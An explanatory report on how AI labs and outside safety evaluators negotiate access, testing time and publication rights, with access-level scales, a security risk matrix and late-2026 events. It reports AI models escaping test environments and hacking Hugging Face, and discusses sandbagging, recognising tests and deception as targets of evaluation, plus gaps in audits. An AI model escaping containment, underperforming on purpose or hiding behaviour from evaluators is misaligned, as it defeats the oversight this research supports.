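# Setting fair terms for external evaluator access when AI labs and auditors disagree

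## What evaluators and labs must agree on, and the ways a third party can settle a disagreement

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the few companies that develop them are usually called labs. An evaluator is an organisation outside the lab that tests its models or examines its safety practices. It can do little without the lab's cooperation, so the two sides have to agree on access terms before work begins: what the evaluator may look at, when and for how long, how deeply it may examine the model and the company, and what it may publish. A disagreement over these terms became public in the autumn of 2026.

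In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In mid-October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared giving away trade secrets. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, so its details should be treated with some caution.

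METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November, shows how such control affects a published evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

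METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have a headline figure but only part of the evidence they need to check it. The figure needs checking because, as Lorica notes, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic's reason also has some merit, since evidence about what makes AI research faster is probably useful to anyone trying to speed it up.

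### Who evaluates, and why labs let them in

An external safety evaluation assesses whether a model, or the way a lab uses and guards it, could cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier labs, groups evaluators' work by what it does for the lab. An evaluator may confirm the lab's own assessment, by re-running its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its results. It may apply its own methods, including deliberate attempts to break the model's safeguards. Or it may provide expertise the lab lacks, for example in biological weapons. An evaluator can review a lab's reasoning mostly from documents, but to replicate a test it needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules.

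Nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes all act as external evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as the company's evaluators. Britain's government evaluator is the AI Security Institute. These categories overlap. METR relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it receives funding from the AI Security Institute and has a paid contract with the European AI Office.

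Labs have a reason to invite external evaluators. Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can see this material and report evidence and reasoned conclusions to everyone else. This is useful only if the evaluator can report conclusions the lab does not welcome, which sometimes happens. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

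### The four terms in dispute

Scope is the question the evaluator may ask and the things it may examine to answer it. It can be as narrow as one model or wide enough to include the lab's monitoring, its incidents and its staff's use of AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a wide scope. It examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Scope matters because a test of the model alone can miss the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

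Timing covers when the evaluation starts, how long it lasts, and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from a particular point in training) the evaluator gets. Apollo Research says that, until recently, external testing often used the final checkpoint shortly before public release, though some of the worst risks may arise while a lab is still using the model internally. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now got days to test where they used to get weeks. Unlike a dispute over the other terms, a dispute over timing is effectively settled in the lab's favor if it lasts past the release date.

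Access level is how much of the model and its surroundings the evaluator can use or inspect. With the shallowest access, the evaluator sends the model ordinary queries, as a customer would. Deeper access may include internal records, unreleased models and the raw text of a model's reasoning. White-box access includes the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its activations (the values it computes while running). The two sides' stated positions are furthest apart on access level. The Frontier Model Forum would give evaluators "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of a lab's own highly privileged employees. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, whose staff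 work inside the lab and use some of its internal systems.

The last term covers confidentiality and publication. It sets out what the evaluator must keep secret, whether the lab can redact or block the evaluator's report, and whether the evaluator may say that this happened. A limitation disclosure is the evaluator's public statement of what it could not see, test or publish. It can preserve much of a report's value because readers learn what is missing. METR had the right to make one in November. It could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

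Publication rules can vary a lot even between the same two parties. METR published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sixteen days apart. In the earlier one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part, though it made no redactions. The later one was published under the November terms, which let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so.

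*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives one reason for evaluators to seek to publish their evidence as well as their verdict. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" much. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If an evaluator publishes only its verdict, the public has to trust one group's opaque judgment, and other researchers have nothing from which to build better standards.

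The four terms also affect each other. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and lost nothing to redaction, while the team with 11 weeks of deep access lost most of its best evidence. Two cases prove little, but the pattern is to be expected, because an evaluator with more access learns more that the lab wants kept quiet. Anyone who rules on access without ruling on publication may just move the dispute from one to the other.

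### What each side brings to the table

Pre-release testing is mostly voluntary, so the lab decides whether to use an evaluator, which one, and whether to invite it back. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access to private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He saw short testing windows and limited access as consequences of this.

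METR has been unusually open about the pressure it faces when working with labs. The Frontier Risk Report explains that in METR's spring 2026 pilot with four labs, each company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, without outsiders knowing. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases, it held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its core assessment. It attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships, but it stands by its conclusions. That seems fair, since the admission suggests some pressure on minor decisions but doesn't show that METR changed a central finding. Still, an evaluator with less secure funding might give way sooner.

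Money can add to the pressure. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though it uses large amounts of free model access from the labs. A firm that depends on fees from the companies it examines has more to lose from a harsh report. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore calls for a ban on payments that depend on the findings, funding that continues after an unflattering result, and protection against retaliatory lawsuits.

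If talks fail, the evaluator can wait until the model is public and test it without the lab's help, as METR did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, according to its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It learns nothing this way about models the lab does not release. The lab can approach another evaluator or release the model without an external evaluation.

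But good evaluators have some leverage too, because by the Frontier Model Forum's own account few organisations can do this work well. Public promises also help them. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Terms have also moved in evaluators' favour. METR once had to submit certain reports to companies for approval, and the 2026 pilot agreements dropped that requirement for its industry-wide report. In November OpenAI signed contracts with four assessors, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the contracts fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

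A fair decider would also have to protect the lab's interests, starting with its trade secrets. Reuters reported that labs worry embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Sharing sensitive material also creates a security risk, because every outsider who holds it is another target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Its defences include a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Labs also hold data belonging to their customers, who never agreed to an inspection. Release schedules matter too, because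 a delay of a few weeks can mean lost sales.

Evaluators concede much of this. The AI Evaluator Forum letter accepts redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, provided the process has a time limit. Its demand for access excludes customer data. The two sides therefore largely agree on which interests deserve protection, but they disagree about who decides whether a particular paragraph threatens one of those interests or merely embarrasses the company.

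### A dispute about the contract, or about what the contract should be

Private contracts govern these arrangements. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its 2026 pilot, much as a firm would for a commercial deal. Two different kinds of dispute can arise around such a contract.

Suppose an agreement lets the lab redact "non-public information", and the lab redacts a figure that a patient reader could work out from its own blog posts. Whether that figure is non-public depends on what the existing contract means, so the third party deciding the dispute can read the contract and ask what the parties agreed.

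Now suppose the two sides have not yet signed an agreement, because the lab wants a right to redact anything non-public and the evaluator will accept redactions only for security and customer data. With no agreed text to interpret, the third party has to decide what the terms should be. It needs a standard from somewhere else, such as the access comparable evaluators get, what the evaluation needs in order to be credible, or the factors set out in a statute. Labour lawyers have long called a disagreement over what existing terms mean a dispute of rights, and a disagreement over what the terms should be a dispute of interests.

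Most arbitration handles disputes of rights, which concern what an existing agreement requires. The dispute over evaluator access is mainly one of interests, which concerns what the terms should be, so ordinary commercial dispute resolution suits it badly. An arbitration clause is part of a contract, so parties who fail to reach a contract usually have no clause to invoke, and courts generally refuse to write the contract for them. A lab and an evaluator could avoid this problem by first signing a short framework agreement to send any terms they cannot settle to a named decider. Otherwise, someone with legal authority over the lab has to step in.

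### The ways to settle it

In negotiation, no one decides the outcome for the parties. Either can walk away before signing, an agreement they sign binds them as a contract, and there is no decision to appeal. In mediation, a neutral person helps them reach a deal but cannot impose one. The parties choose the mediator themselves or ask an institution to choose. A settlement they sign binds them as a contract, as in negotiation.

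The next forms produce a binding determination, a third party's decision that both sides must follow. In expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to answer a defined question, often a technical one or a valuation. They name the expert or agree on a body to choose one. Their contract makes the answer binding, and courts interfere only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an expert who answered the wrong question. For example, a security specialist could decide whether a disputed passage would help an attacker.

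Arbitration is like a private court. The parties, or an institution they have agreed on, appoint one or more arbitrators, who hear both sides and issue a decision, called an award. Courts enforce awards, even across borders under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states. They will set an award aside if the procedure was unfair or the arbitrator had no authority over the matter, but ordinarily not if the arbitrator got the facts wrong. The parties can also limit the arbitrator's freedom, for instance by requiring the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer.

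Expert determination and arbitration normally require consent, so a lab can refuse them. Statutory adjudication removes that choice by giving either party to a certain kind of contract a legal right to a quick decision, whatever the contract says. The standard example is British construction law, where the adjudicator is named in the contract or chosen by a nominating body. The decision normally comes within 28 days and binds the parties until a court, an arbitrator or their own agreement finally settles the dispute. Because the process requires a contract, it mostly serves disputes over existing contractual rights.

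A tribunal is a standing public body with state-appointed members and powers set by statute. Where the statute allows, one party can bring a case without the other's consent. A rate-setting tribunal uses such powers to set the price and terms of a deal when the parties cannot agree, so it can settle disputes of interests in the full sense. Its decision is legally binding, and the loser can usually appeal to a higher court, often only on points of law.

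If the legislature has given it the power, a regulator can order a lab to provide access to a model without waiting for a dispute between the lab and an evaluator. The regulator acts on its own judgment of the public interest and can penalize a lab that refuses. The lab can challenge the order in court, where judges often ask only whether the regulator stayed within its powers and followed a fair procedure. If the regulator uses an evaluator, the evaluator works under the regulator's authority and doesn't need the lab's invitation.

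## Model access and testing time: what evaluators ask for and what they get

A third party asked to settle access terms would have to rule on specific items, because "deeper access" covers very different things. Evaluators learn different things from turning off a safety filter than from reading a model's activations, and the two expose the lab to different losses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide the subject into access to the model, information about it, and time. They place grey-box access, which lets evaluators see or adjust some of the model's internals, between black-box access, which allows only queries, and white-box access.

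### What each kind of access can establish

An evaluator with ordinary customer access can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by getting the model to use it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because a filter may have blocked the answer, the evaluator may have phrased the request badly, and nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs. Usage limits may also leave too few attempts for a sound statistical result. The lab risks little by granting this access, since it will sell the same access to everyone after release. However, a competitor could collect answers in bulk and train a copy of the model on them (distillation).

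Labs also run classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Switching them off shows an evaluator what the model would do for an attacker who had got past them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), labs typically assess both a model's capabilities and the measures meant to contain them. An evaluator checking both needs the classifiers off to test the capabilities and on to test the containment. This testing is risky for the lab because a record of how its classifiers fail would be very useful to an attacker.

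Even without filters, most released models decline dangerous requests because they were trained to. A "helpful-only" model is a version without that training. If it answers a question about a pathogen poorly, it probably lacks the knowledge, so the evaluator gets a much better idea of the worst case. But a dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's password, could ask the same model for help with a cyberattack.

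Many models write out raw reasoning text, or chain of thought, before they answer. This text can show whether a model failed at a task or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging, and whether it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research raised the concern that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have shown a low rate of deception either because it was honest or because it recognised the tests. Raw reasoning is reliable evidence only to the extent that it matches what the model actually computes, and Charnock and colleagues list the lab's methods for keeping reasoning faithful among the things an evaluator might ask about. For the lab, sharing raw reasoning carries a risk because a competitor could train on it, as with other model outputs.

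Earlier checkpoints let an evaluator follow a capability as it develops and test a model before the lab's staff depend on it, as Apollo Research wants. But a model can change a good deal in the last month before release, so early results may describe a version that nobody ends up using. The evaluator therefore also needs a way to confirm that its findings hold for the released model. Early access also means that the lab shows an outsider what it is building before release.

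Grey-box access starts with the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token, or small piece of text, at each step. Customers may never see these probabilities. Suppose a model would give a particular short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it, because 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can multiply them across the answer's tokens and get the one-in-10,000 figure directly. This works best for short answers with fixed wording. Labs worry about sharing these probabilities because researchers have used them to work out details of a commercial model's architecture.

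Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal. It also produces datasets and methods for defeating safeguards, and these could do harm if they leaked.

With white-box access, an evaluator can read and alter a model's activations while it runs, and can use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The evaluator can also look for internal signs that the model represents its own answer as false. The best argument for white-box access is that a model that hides an ability in everything it writes may still leave traces of it in its activations. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models, whose weights anyone can download. The benefit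 probably carries over to closed models, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried such access on one. White-box access also poses the greatest risk to the lab, since an outsider with activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even weights.

Internal records show things that testing the model cannot, such as whether the lab ran the tests it described and reported all of the results. Disclosure varies widely. At the low end, a lab answers yes or no to a question about its results, as OpenAI did when it told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's. In a fuller disclosure, the lab describes its methods and sample sizes, and in the fullest, it shares complete reports and transcripts. Records about training data may be the most sensitive, because a competitor could use them to copy how the lab selects and cleans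 data without needing access to the model.

Evaluators don't have to take these steps in order. In its autumn work at Anthropic, METR went straight to internal data and interviews. One kind of access also doesn't reliably replace another. For example, even an evaluator who has the whole training dataset will find it very hard to use queries to detect a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger.

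### How much confidence the access buys

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start with the conclusion an outsider wants to rely on, then work out what access it requires. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What an auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several checkpoints, reasoning text, filters on or off, some documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
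| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision and incident records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
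| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the lab's word. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might report that it repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor needs records and interviews to support the second statement, and extra querying cannot replace them.

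A third party trying to resolve a dispute can start by asking what the lab wants from the evaluation. If the lab wants to tell the public that an outsider confirmed its release procedure, it would struggle to justify refusing the access needed to confirm it. If it wants only a check for obvious dangerous capabilities, the evaluator needs much less access.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. The two higher levels were not yet feasible. They thought these might become feasible in early and late 2027 respectively, assuming large investments that started soon.

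Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels are a separate scale, despite the similar name, and describe what the evaluator receives rather than how far to trust the result. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and they think it might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

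Neither scale is safe to write into a contract by name. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as black-box access but include logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, adds a third version. It borrows the AL1 to AL3 labels but puts raw reasoning text and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to its model) in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. An evaluator and a lab could therefore agree on "AL1 access" and discover only when testing starts that they disagree about whether it includes the reasoning text, which a contract listing each item of access would avoid.

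### What labs have granted

The most comparable figures come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies. The July edition draws on company documents and the companies' own survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it predates the autumn's pledges. The table compares its figures with those from the previous edition, published in late 2025. Each duration is the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release.

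| Company | Longest access, late 2025 | Longest access, mid-2026 | Deepest access reported, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks (GPT-5) | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks (GPT-5.5) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
| Google DeepMind | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Filters off |
| Anthropic | Not given (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Not given (Claude Opus 4.7) | Unreleased checkpoint with full reasoning text |
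| Meta | Not given (Llama 4) | Not given (Muse Spark) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters |
| xAI | Over 5 weeks (Grok 4) | Not given (Grok 4.1) | Not given |

The other companies in the July edition were further behind. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

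Every depth of access in the last column counts as black-box under Charnock and colleagues' definitions. The leading labs had gone well beyond ordinary customer access, but none reported giving an outside evaluator its flagship model's token probabilities or activations. OpenAI did give Britain's AI Security Institute unusual material on its safeguards, including the design of its monitoring system and the monitoring models' reasoning text. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evaluators higher usage limits than customers, but did not remove the limits.

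The institute looked for whether any company had hired independent experts to check its internal tests for dangerous capabilities, and found no mention of this for any of the nine flagship models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a common yardstick for testing time, treats at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Three weeks falls short of that, and these figures are maximums, so other evaluators of the same models may have had less. Charnock and colleagues found that Anthropic gave the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most a week. They also concluded that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI contradicted this in its survey answer, saying that an evaluator had more than five weeks, but it did not name the evaluator, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

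Google DeepMind's maximum fell between the two editions. That fits testers' complaints to Axios about shrinking testing windows, although two models from one company are too few to show a trend.

A short testing window limits the kinds of tests an evaluator can run, as well as their number. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run tests it already has and try standard ways of getting past the safeguards. It usually can't design a test for the new model's particular abilities, build the software that lets the model act as an agent, or rerun a test that broke. As a result, it will probably underestimate what the model can do. A longer window takes more of the lab staff's time for supervision and may delay the release, and there is no agreed way to weigh that against a missed danger.

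Labs can partly make up for a short testing window by giving evaluators deeper access. Token probabilities let evaluators get a precise answer from fewer samples, and good documentation spares them some of the work of learning the system. But handing over thousands of pages of records in the last week would achieve very little, because nobody would have time to read them. A ruling on access should therefore set time and depth together.

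When testing ends also matters. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidate, but the outside safety tests finished only after the company had put the model into broad internal use. Meta reported that the tests of Muse Spark finished before that model went into broad internal use. An early checkpoint therefore only partly addresses Apollo Research's complaint about late testing, because the evaluator also has to finish before the lab's own staff start to rely on the model.

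### AEF-1, the evaluators' own minimum terms

AEF-1 is the closest thing to a set of standard terms. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in 2025 to set minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Staff of METR and of Transluce, another evaluator, helped write it, so it shows what evaluators think they cannot work without. Charnock and colleagues describe its main provisions on access.

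The central rule entitles the evaluator to enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under evaluation. The access needed therefore depends on the question. Testing whether a model refuses to help with weapons may need only queries, while a claim that the model is not sandbagging is hard to support without access to its internals. The rule is sensible, but the lab and the evaluator can both accept it and still disagree about how much access is enough.

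A provision on information covers system prompts, the training process and data, the lab's existing evaluation results, and known vulnerabilities, as far as each is relevant to a trustworthy evaluation. The concrete list helps, though labs and evaluators could still disagree about what is "relevant".

The provision on fine-tuning is much easier to apply, because anyone can look up whether a lab's customers can fine-tune a model. If they can, the evaluator should be able to as well, since a customer could train away safeguards that the evaluator had tested only in their original form. A third party could extend the same idea to other terms and give the evaluator at least the powers that the model's most privileged user will have.

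Charnock and colleagues think such standards would help labs in practice, because the two sides would spend less time negotiating each evaluation from scratch. They also think labs can clearly provide AL2. OpenAI offered customers fine-tuning and token probabilities on some models as early as 2023, so a lab that refuses an evaluator the same access now would need to explain what has changed. It may be able to point to a 2024 attack that used token probabilities to uncover details of a model's architecture.

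### The labs' security case

Hurel and colleagues' access–risk matrix is the fullest statement of the security concerns. Google supported the project, although the views are the authors' own. Contributors included 39 experts from labs, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. The matrix rates how much each type of access would enable each type of harm. Some of its ratings are shown below, with a dash where the authors saw no applicable risk.

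| Access | Model theft | Rebuilding the model from know-how | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

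A "high" rating means that the access would be a main route for that kind of attack, not that an attack is likely. The authors call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of their real examples did not involve evaluators. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate controls and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a serious precedent for the risk of giving evaluators the weights, but it is much weaker evidence about evaluators who work through an interface while the weights stay on the lab's servers.

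The matrix supports the evaluators' case in one respect. "White-box access" usually covers both reading a model's internals and changing them, but Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change them the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. An evaluator looking for signs of sandbagging mostly needs to read the internals. A third party could provide read access through a controlled interface and allow changes only to an isolated copy. The lab would still bear some risk, since activations reveal something about the model.

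Stolen passwords and accounts that nobody closes are a danger at nearly every level of access. In one mild case, someone stole a METR key that opened only public models. Ordinary remedies include hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and accounts limited to the task. Labs can fairly insist on all of these, and evaluators lose almost nothing by agreeing.

Hurel and colleagues focus on human attackers and human mistakes, and say little about the possibility that the model itself causes a security problem. In 2026, models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside evaluators. Cyber tests often give a capable model hacking tools and turn off its safeguards, so a poorly sealed test environment puts third parties at risk as well as the lab. This seems to be the labs' strongest argument, and it supports giving them a right to inspect the evaluator's test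 environment before they hand over a helpful-only model. It doesn't support refusing to share token probabilities or internal records, because these give the model no new way to escape the test environment.

Some security measures can expose an evaluator's questions to the lab. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which would help catch theft. But a lab that can read the questions can train its next model to answer them well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation's independence or its results unless the evaluator has privacy too. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor keeps evaluators' inputs and outputs unless the evaluators agree to share them. OpenAI offers similar terms on request, when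 technically feasible.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, could in principle run an evaluator's test on a lab's model without revealing either party's secrets to the other. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but Brundage and colleagues note that they tested only small systems that were not in commercial use.

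## From pledges to contracts: how embedded evaluators' terms were negotiated in late 2026

In September 2026, the heads of the leading labs promised outside evaluators much more access than a few weeks of queries. The promises followed a serious security failure. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Apollo Research argued that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught such an incident, because it arose much earlier in development. To catch it, an evaluator would probably have had to be inside the company at the time.

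Amodei and other lab leaders presented embedded evaluators as the first step in pacing frontier development, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging the same for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase as "employee-like access".

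These pledges left the terms of access and publication unclear. Employees' access varies widely with their jobs, so "employee-level" access means little without specifying which employees. As Reuters described it, Amodei's promise that labs would have no editorial control covered evaluators' key findings. A lab could keep that promise and still remove the evidence behind those findings, and METR's November report on Anthropic was fairly close to such a case.

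The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's pledge. It welcomed the calls for embedded evaluation, citing posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and set five minimum conditions:

1. Labs should use evaluators that they neither own nor govern and that do no other significant business with them. The evaluators should keep full editorial control.
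2. Each lab should embed several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourage them to share where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Labs should keep non-disclosure agreements narrow, let evaluators speak to the board without a filter, and redact only to protect critical interests and within a time limit.
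4. Labs should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators should get the access of the lab's own highly privileged employees.

The fifth condition defines "employee-level" access as the access given to senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. It covers physical spaces and candid one-on-one conversations as well as systems and data. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, all in a personal capacity. The letter therefore partly reflects what one side of the coming negotiation wanted.

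None of the five conditions specifies who should settle a disagreement. The letter leaves the parties to judge whether an evaluation method was "reasonable" or an interest in secrecy "critical". It states that such conditions should increasingly be codified and enforced, but not by whom.

OpenAI published its own list on 22 September. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the list named four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix the problems they found before publication. Eight days later, Apollo Research proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings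 had little influence on the lab's decisions.

### What the two sides were arguing about

OpenAI's earlier contracts show how far the negotiations had to go. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with outside testers, which required evaluators to submit any publication to OpenAI and get written approval. Confidential information included the evaluator's own work product and the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date. It also included the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator needed OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what rules it had worked under. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it had approved several critical-risk reports by METR, Apollo Research and others, although it could have refused.

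Editorial independence is hard to reconcile with a right of approval, and publication became a main point of contention. In Reuters' 13 October account of the talks, one person familiar with past dealings said the subject causes so many arguments because the information a lab considers its crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a lab trains its model to behave well is useful to both a safety researcher and a competitor.

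The two security measures that Reuters reported would affect evaluators differently. Having lab employees watch embedded evaluators would make it harder to steal secrets, but the lab would see what the evaluators were looking for, and staff might be less frank with a colleague in the room. Barring individual evaluators from working at two labs at once would do little harm, since METR could send different people to each company. Barring whole organisations would do much more damage, and would have made METR's spring pilot with four labs impossible. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November and appeared on OpenAI's list of assessors eleven days later, so whatever restriction survived the talks did not stop an organisation from moving quickly between the two labs.

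Reuters also reported some experts' warning that, without agreed standards or legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While these talks were under way, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also asked METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both versions of what happened.

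When the news broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company cited a thorough investigation. It also said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had disclosed.

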